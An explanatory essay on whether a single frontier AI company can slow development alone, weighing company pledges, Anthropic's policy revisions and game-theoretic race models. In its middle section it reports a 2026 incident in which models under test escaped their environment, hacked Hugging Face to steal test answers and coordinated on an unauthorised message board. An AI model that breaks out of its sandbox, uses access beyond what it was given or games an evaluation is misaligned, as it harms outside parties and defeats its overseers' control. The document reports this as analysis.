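# Can a Frontier AI Company Slow Down Alone? Race Pressure and Activist Demands

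## What the companies say they cannot do alone

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are a small number of them, nearly all in the United States or China. In 2026 the heads and chief scientists of leading American developers said publicly that AI was advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up and that the industry ought to slow down. They also said that no company could do this alone. Anyone who asks a single company to slow down will hear this answer and has to decide how much of it to believe.

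The best-known wording comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed in July 2026. They wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back. Connor Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, also thought the companies saw themselves in this position, explaining in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But a prisoner's dilemma implies that a company would keep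 racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped, which is not what the companies say about themselves.

Race pressure is a more neutral term for what the employees describe, the loss a company expects if it slows down while its rivals do not. The idea predates the petition. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) wrote of "intense commercial competitive pressure" and a possible race to the bottom on safety.

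The strength of the claim depends on who makes it. The petition mentions only pressure, but Axios took it to mean that no lab "can afford" to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi collected comments from signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally", while a colleague wrote that pacing is "not possible for the labs to do on their own". Showing that labs are unwilling to stop alone takes different evidence from showing that they are unable to. Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of AI-assisted research, that a pause by a single lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a joint one.

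### The companies and their owners

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it, and Microsoft holds a large stake. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is also a public benefit corporation. Amazon and Google are among its investors, and Fortune (2026) put its value in June at almost $1 trillion. Both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay his company's listing.

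Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta can both pay for AI out of advertising revenue, and their founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. Elon Musk's AI company, formerly a separate firm called xAI, is now SpaceXAI, part of his rocket company SpaceX.

The leading Chinese developers have different backers. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud computing group, trains its own Qwen models and has also invested in Moonshot AI, a younger company that relies on venture capital. Chinese developers have released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A developer cannot take such a model back once others have copied it, so a later decision to slow down would not affect copies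 already in circulation.

### Where in a model's life a company can slow down

In late 2026, Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data on many thousands of specialised chips, before the developer refines it for use. Delaying it pushes back everything that depends on the new model.

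Later training makes a pretrained model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI halted this kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. A company that pauses at this stage can still pretrain other models.

Internal use begins when employees start working with a model that the public does not have. This stage is easy to overlook, but it has become one of the most important because the model can help build the next one. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, 2026, but it had already polled 130 of its research staff in March about working with it. The median respondent estimated that Mythos raised their output about fourfold compared with working without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller.

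The last stage is release, when customers get access. Holding a model back costs the company revenue and protects the public from misuse, but it need not slow research. A company that promised to "slow down" only its releases could still use its best model to help build the next one for as long as it liked.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that when the company restricted work on one class of models in August 2026, other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing capacity in the workloads examined. A pause, meaning a halt to training or some stage of it for a stated time or until a condition is met, may therefore slow one model but leave the company about as busy as before. Pacing is the milder idea of limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. Martin traces the industry's preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism. On this view, somebody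 will invent the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to get safeguards in place.

### Can it, would it gain, and can anyone make it?

A concession is something a company does or gives up because others demanded it. A unilateral step is a sacrifice a company makes for safety without waiting for its rivals. One act can be both, as when a company gives in to protesters while its competitors carry on. In July 2026, OpenAI took a unilateral step by placing restrictions on its research systems that it said came "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI 2026). The restrictions followed an accident, and no outside demand prompted them.

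In a conditional promise, a company says it will slow down if specified other developers do too. Anthropic made one in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise requires nothing of the company until the condition is met, and a company can make it sincerely while expecting never to have to keep it.

Arguments about slowing down alone often confuse whether a company can slow down with whether it would gain by doing so. Companies control their own training runs, and the delays just described show that they can slow down, at least for weeks. Whether a company would gain by it is much harder to answer. An executive who says "we can't" usually means that the company wouldn't gain.

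Even a company that cares only about safety, and not about profit, may decline to slow down. Anthropic argues that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Thezvi, however, thinks that the labs are all "massively underinvesting" in safety, and that it would be in each lab's own interest to move people and computing power into it, even if this slowed the lab down somewhat. If that is right, race pressure would not prevent companies from doing part of what activists want.

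Some also suspect that calls for a general slowdown benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before its June warning. None of this shows that the warnings were insincere, but it does show why outsiders would want to see the company give something up before they gave the warnings much credit.

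Whether outsiders can make a company slow down depends on their leverage. A company with no reason of its own to slow down may still do so if refusing would hurt it more than complying. Legislators, customers, investors and employees can all make refusal more damaging, though to very different degrees. Their success also depends on what they ask for. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state lawmakers called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing at once. Any company can respond to such a demand by saying that it is waiting for the others.

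### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn recalled, went on to join the race with his own company, xAI. No pause followed, and according to the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, continued research produced systems far more powerful than the original GPT-4.

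Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though TIME noted that nobody from Meta had. The statement did not ask for a halt, and the company leaders may have signed partly because it required nothing of them. But the pause letter's failure does not show what one company might have granted if people had pressed it alone, because the letter addressed every laboratory at once.

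By 2026 AI had begun to speed up AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. In its full form, a model would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June that it had not reached this point. But Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a recurring test, Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small model and asks it to make that code run faster. The best model made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

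Judgement about what to try next lagged behind. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos beat the human choice 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. OpenAI's figures from September show a similar pattern. Its agents, models that carry out many steps of a task with software tools, were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday its research staff put in. Yet over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

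Neither company treats these numbers as a measure of overall progress. Faster coding shifts the bottleneck to human review or computing power, and Anthropic says its estimate of eight times as much code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that some outside critics doubted the June warning altogether. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a better than 60 percent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

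When AI models help build their successors, a rival that carries on while a company pauses gains more than the weeks of the pause, because its better model then does more of the work on the next one. Racing also becomes more dangerous, because people write and check a shrinking share of what goes into each new model.

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing. To measure how well they could hack, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters that protect the public versions. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found an unknown flaw in software there and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, then broke into its systems and took the answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

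The scale of the incident became clear only in late August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, and the models were only pursuing a better test score, so ordinary products may not behave the same way. But the incident is hard to dismiss as evidence of what can go wrong inside a frontier developer. The harm came from an internal test, and one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about release dates would not have prevented it.

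In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow its gains in capability. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day.

### How to judge the claim

The first question is what each company has promised, and on what conditions. The second is whether slowing alone would be irrational, which depends on what the company wants and what it expects its rivals to do. A company that is ahead can lose some time and still be ahead, so we also need to estimate its lead, the time a follower would need to reach its present capability. Even with a long enough lead, its investors may not let it slow down. Competition law may prevent an agreement with its rivals, and even a lawful agreement among American companies would leave the objection that China would carry on.

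Activists can check companies' claims about what they can give up alone against what those companies have already given up alone. They can then choose a demand that a single company is able to grant, and work out how to turn several separate promises into a joint one.

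## Read each company's promise and its conditions

Promises to slow down sound alike in headlines, but they commit the people who make them to very different things. To understand a promise, a reader needs to know who must slow down first, which rivals must join, and whether China or a government must take part. The reader also needs to know what event would trigger the promise, who would verify that event, and what the company would lose by breaking its word.

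Any party that has to join can stop the promise from taking effect. A company waiting for one named rival needs only that rival to agree, while a company waiting for every developer in every country needs dozens of agreements, most of them from people it cannot influence. Compliance is also hard to verify, because developers use their best models internally before announcing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A rival that had promised to match Anthropic's pace in the weeks before that announcement would not have known what the pace was.

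### What the leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and every country paused too. He said he thought so. The question was hypothetical, and under its condition any one country could prevent the pause by refusing to join.

Amodei gave more specific conditions than Hassabis. On a panel with Hassabis that week, he said he could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out. His slowdown therefore depended on action by one government and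 then one rival, a far shorter list than Hassabis's, though it left out OpenAI.

Amodei's September essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and who accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In the essay, Amodei made one unconditional commitment, that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace and asked governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators would only observe and report. Limits on pace would come in a later step, which frontier companies in democratic countries would have to take together, in some cases with government support because of legal obstacles.

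Under this plan, democracies could slow down without China's agreement, but China's progress limits how much. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that democracies could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over authoritarian regimes. Beyond that point, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The other leaders replied the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of these posts made a promise, so none attached conditions. Berkowitz overstated them in concluding that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported, however, that within days OpenAI too had committed to embedded evaluators.

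| Statement | Which rivals must join | China or a government | What must happen first | Who verifies | Is the speaker bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Davos, January 2026 | Every other company | Every country | A general pause | Not stated | No, he answered a hypothetical question |
| Amodei, Davos, January 2026 | Google DeepMind | The US must stop selling advanced chips to China | The end of chip sales, then talks | Not stated | No, he expressed confidence in a deal |
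| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other developers near the frontier | Chinese developers count if they are near the frontier | Rivals slow down or pause | Rivals' slowdown must be verifiable | No, it stated an expectation |
| Amodei, September 12, on evaluators | None | None, though he wants governments to require it of others | Nothing | The evaluators themselves | By a public commitment without legal force |
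| Amodei, September 12, on limits to pace | Frontier companies in democracies | Government support for some forms; the lead over China caps the slowdown | Agreement among the companies | Embedded evaluators | No, he made a proposal |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, September 12 | None named | None named | Not stated | Not stated | No, they endorsed Amodei's view |

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to drop one of the conditions and pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies being regulated. Sacks was not asking for a slowdown, which he had spent the day arguing would let adversaries catch up. But his challenge is fair, because Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination need government support, which implies that others do not.

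Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not among the leaders who spoke up on September 12. Later that month, Meta joined a White House accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. His statement concerns supervision, and a company can undergo many audits without slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is no more binding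 on Meta than Altman's post is on OpenAI, though the White House was considering giving it legal force.

### OpenAI's charter and its clause on careless rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. That promise looks odd beside the statements of 2026. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

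The charter requires only that the rival be ahead and responsible. Nobody else has to slow down, and the promise doesn't depend on China or any government. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. Karpf thought in 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the cautious company, so someone could argue that the conditions had been met. OpenAI kept competing, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this broke the charter.

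In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it tests models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. The revision included a clause about rivals that works in the opposite direction to the charter. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that real-world risks had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

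These restrictions matter because outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI has made the public acknowledgement, even though OpenAI itself judges the rest. But OpenAI would still consider loosening its safeguards if a single rival was careless, while Hassabis would support a pause only if every company and country joined.

### Anthropic's pledge, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made the strongest written promise of these companies and later withdrew it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out its rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. The policy tied increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what a model could do. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

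Judged by the questions above, this promise depended unusually little on others. Anthropic would slow down first, without requiring any rival or government to act. The trigger was the capability of its own model. Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the results, so outsiders had to take a good deal on trust, but it could not use a competitor's actions as an excuse for not slowing down.

Anthropic's 2023 text included a footnote making an exception for an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version widened the exception. If any other frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements,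 since it would be adding little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter cycle left too little time for better methods. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its third level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that level to a model for the first time. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons are persuasive. The changes also show that the company could alter the terms of its promise shortly before it had to meet them.

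The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By early 2026 this commitment was becoming harder to apply. On February 10 Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

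Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which all would be better off acting together but each has reason not to act alone. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

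The two lists differ widely. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic promised, among other things, to log all its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, run ambitious security projects and publish Risk Reports. It recommended that developers across the industry make a strong argument that not even teams backed by leading states could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves were unlikely to cause one. A company can keep logs on its own while racing, but having to make that argument might force it to stop.

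### What the appendix on competitors requires

Version 3.0 kept some promises to delay. An appendix lists three situations and what Anthropic would do in each. The situations depend mostly on "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay until it has done so. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant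 effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose that three companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no significant lead, so the promise for a leader does not apply. One competitor cannot make a strong safety argument, so the promise to match careful rivals does not apply either. Anthropic therefore has no obligation to delay in the situation people mean when they talk about a race. The appendix also puts the burden of proof on the case for delay, so neither promise takes effect if the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it often will be.

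Anthropic has since revised the text several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, goes a little further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. That statement applies to the close race with a careless rival, but Anthropic still has not promised to pause in that case.

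The trigger has changed as well. In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The July version's threshold is met if Anthropic's models can fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates to double its previous rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling is a demanding standard because yearly gains multiply. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year would have to bring a gain of about 81-fold.

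Anthropic also clarified in July that steady overall progress would not meet the doubling test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that in such a case the existing trend would probably continue, with AI making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That may be correct, but under this test models could do much of the company's research without ever triggering the promises in the appendix.

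### Who enforces the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. Under version 3.0 of the policy, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors, if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals pose the same risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report by reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can publish their criticism, but they cannot stop a training run.

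Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Nothing requires a waiting period. A company under pressure could therefore revise an inconvenient promise and comply with the revised version the same day.

The law only partly holds companies to their promises. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face fines. But each developer writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for complying with such laws, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate SB 53.

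### Was it a broken promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the February change to TIME. He said the company felt that stopping model training would not help anyone. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense when AI was advancing so fast and competitors were racing ahead. TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge, and critics accused the company of breaking its word.

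They have a good case. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and the setback is greatest when rivals don't pause too. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. It also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while others continued without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the pledge because of a setback it only anticipated. The pledge had lasted two years and five months, and it had been relied on by employees who joined because of it and legislators who treated it as a model. GovAI noted that frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and worried that other developers would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own.

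Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it published both the new text and its reasons for the change. GovAI was sympathetic to a further argument, that the change made the policy more honest. If Anthropic would not in fact have paused alone, a policy that claimed otherwise misled everyone who read it, and it was better to admit this before a crisis than during one.

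The honesty argument justifies announcing the change, but it does not show that the change was right, because Anthropic could also have been honest by keeping the pledge and meaning it. Whether pausing alone would have helped nobody depends on what rivals would have done. The episode does show that a written commitment is less reliable when it is part of a "living document", because when the two ideas conflicted, Anthropic revised the document rather than keep the commitment.

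Distrust has not faded since. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that by late November, Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community it had once counted as its closest ally. Anthropic's October roadmap promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

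Amodei made a further promise in November. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't require a rival or government to act first, but it does depend on a change of belief at Anthropic, which outsiders cannot observe or verify. In the same passage, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. That seems to conflict with the company's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so. Anthropic should be asked which position it now holds.

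### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's promises also depend on what its rivals do. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The first version, from May 2024, listed a hold on further development or deployment as one possible response if safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2025 the company added that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

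Anthropic did something close to that a year later and attracted much more anger. Google DeepMind had never made such a firm pledge, so it had less to take back. Activists who compare companies by their broken promises will be hardest on the ones that promised most. Comparing what each company is obliged to do today is fairer and more useful.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to halt development if a model reaches what the company calls the critical level of risk, and not to resume until it has reduced the danger. A model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a rival's model, or any other available tool, already made the attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. A competitor's recklessness could therefore cancel Meta's promise to stop, even though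 the framework never mentions a competitor's pace.

### When every company waits for every other

Suppose OpenAI sincerely promises to slow down once Anthropic has, and Anthropic sincerely promises to slow down once OpenAI has. If both are racing, neither condition is met, so both can keep racing without breaking their promises. They would also be keeping their promises if both had already slowed down, but nothing in the promises would move them from racing to slowing down.

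The problem gets worse with more companies. If four companies each promise to slow down once the other three have, three must slow down without any obligation before any promise takes effect. If the promises also require a fifth company to slow down, and that company has promised nothing, as Meta has promised nothing about pace, none of the four promises can take effect until the fifth company slows down voluntarily. Requiring every country to join, as Chang's question to Hassabis did, creates the same problem on a larger scale.

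Small changes in the wording of a promise can make a large difference. If each of the four companies had promised to slow down once any one of the others did, one company slowing down could lead the other three to do the same. The companies could also agree to start on the same day. Then no company would have to go first, but the agreement would be subject to competition law. So when a leader says his company would slow down if others did, the most useful reply is to ask which others, and how many would be enough.

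## Work out when slowing alone is irrational

A company that waits for its rivals to slow down first may have no better option, or it may be missing an outcome it would prefer. Two games show the difference. In both, companies A and B each choose once whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented and cover everything a company cares about, from profit to survival. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

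In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing while the other slows down:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

In the assurance game, which many writers call a stag hunt, both companies like mutual restraint best:

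| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A should do whatever B does. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. A company that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, and it can still be honest in saying it would rather everyone slowed down.

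The requirement gets much stricter with more companies. If there are five, and a single racer spoils the result for all who slowed, A needs a better than two-thirds chance that all four others slow. If they decide independently and each slows with probability q, that chance is q⁴, so q must be at least about 90 percent. At 80 percent, the chance that all four slow is only 41 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that one racer is enough to spoil the result. If the companies that slowed could tolerate one racer, each rival would need to be only about 71 percent likely to slow. The decisions may also not be independent, because companies watch each other and one slowdown may make the next more likely.

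### What a conditional promise is worth

Suppose B promises to slow down if A does. In the prisoner's dilemma, once A has slowed, B gets 4 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it. A can't rely on the promise unless B would lose more than one point for breaking it, perhaps through fines or staff departures. In the assurance game, B gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so B will keep it even without a penalty. If B can see that A has slowed, A can safely go first, losing only what B gains before responding.

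Activists can't tell from the promise which game B is playing. A company that races benefits from its rival's restraint in both tables, so a company that intends to race has a reason to make the same promise. Activists can learn more by asking an executive whether the company would gain by continuing if every rival had verifiably stopped. If so, its conditional promise needs a penalty attached. If not, the company needs only enough confidence that its rivals will stop, and activists can fairly ask what would give it that confidence.

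### When racing endangers the racer

The danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when this happens. If nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, nobody gains or loses. A company that builds it alone wins a prize W if it keeps control. With probability P it loses control, and everyone suffers a loss D. Building alone therefore has an expected value of (1 − P)W − PD, which is negative when P exceeds W/(W + D).

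If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more. If they also think catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, then by their own estimates they would do better to stop if their rivals stopped. One commenter doubted that they see catastrophe as that much worse. A leader who expects advanced AI to save him from dying of old age may value winning about as much as he fears catastrophe, which pushes the threshold back towards 50 percent.

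Passing the threshold does not make it rational for A to stop alone. In this model, if the rival is racing anyway, somebody's AI will come first and will go wrong with probability P, whether or not A races. The loss PD is therefore the same for A either way and cancels out, so A's choice depends only on the difference between winning and losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence as one in which the shared catastrophe cancels in this way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

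The cancellation depends on the questionable assumption that a second racer adds no danger. The post's author conceded in the comments that if the losing racer's AI can also cause the catastrophe, pausing may be best whatever the rival does. If one racer creates a 10 percent risk and two create 15 percent, A removes five percentage points of risk by staying out. Leaving that added risk aside, the tables make racing against a rival that races worth two points more than slowing, so A should stop alone if it counts catastrophe as a loss of more than 40 points. The intrusion at Hugging Face came out of one company's internal testing, and another company running similar tests would add to that kind of risk.

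*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time between profit-seeking firms, assuming that a firm that stops can never restart. When risk is low compared with the profit from further development, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. If the news travels slowly, both can end up racing until disaster because each expects the other to keep going. But faster news doesn't always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops first.

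In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous an all-out race would be. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Between that value and (1 − g)α, they can sustain either a race or a permanent slowdown. Above (1 − g)α, an all-out race breaks down because a leader gains by slowing briefly, even if its rival never slows.

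In one example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The leader has a small lead over a rival that never slows. If the leader keeps pace with safety until the rival catches up and then races, it expects to earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, it expects to earn 0.3448. Slowing alone is therefore irrational here, but it costs the leader only about 1.5 percent of its expected profit. An executive can be right that the company would lose money by slowing alone and still greatly exaggerate how much.

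### Choosing how much safety to give up

Real companies can be more or less careful, and the best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows for this. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

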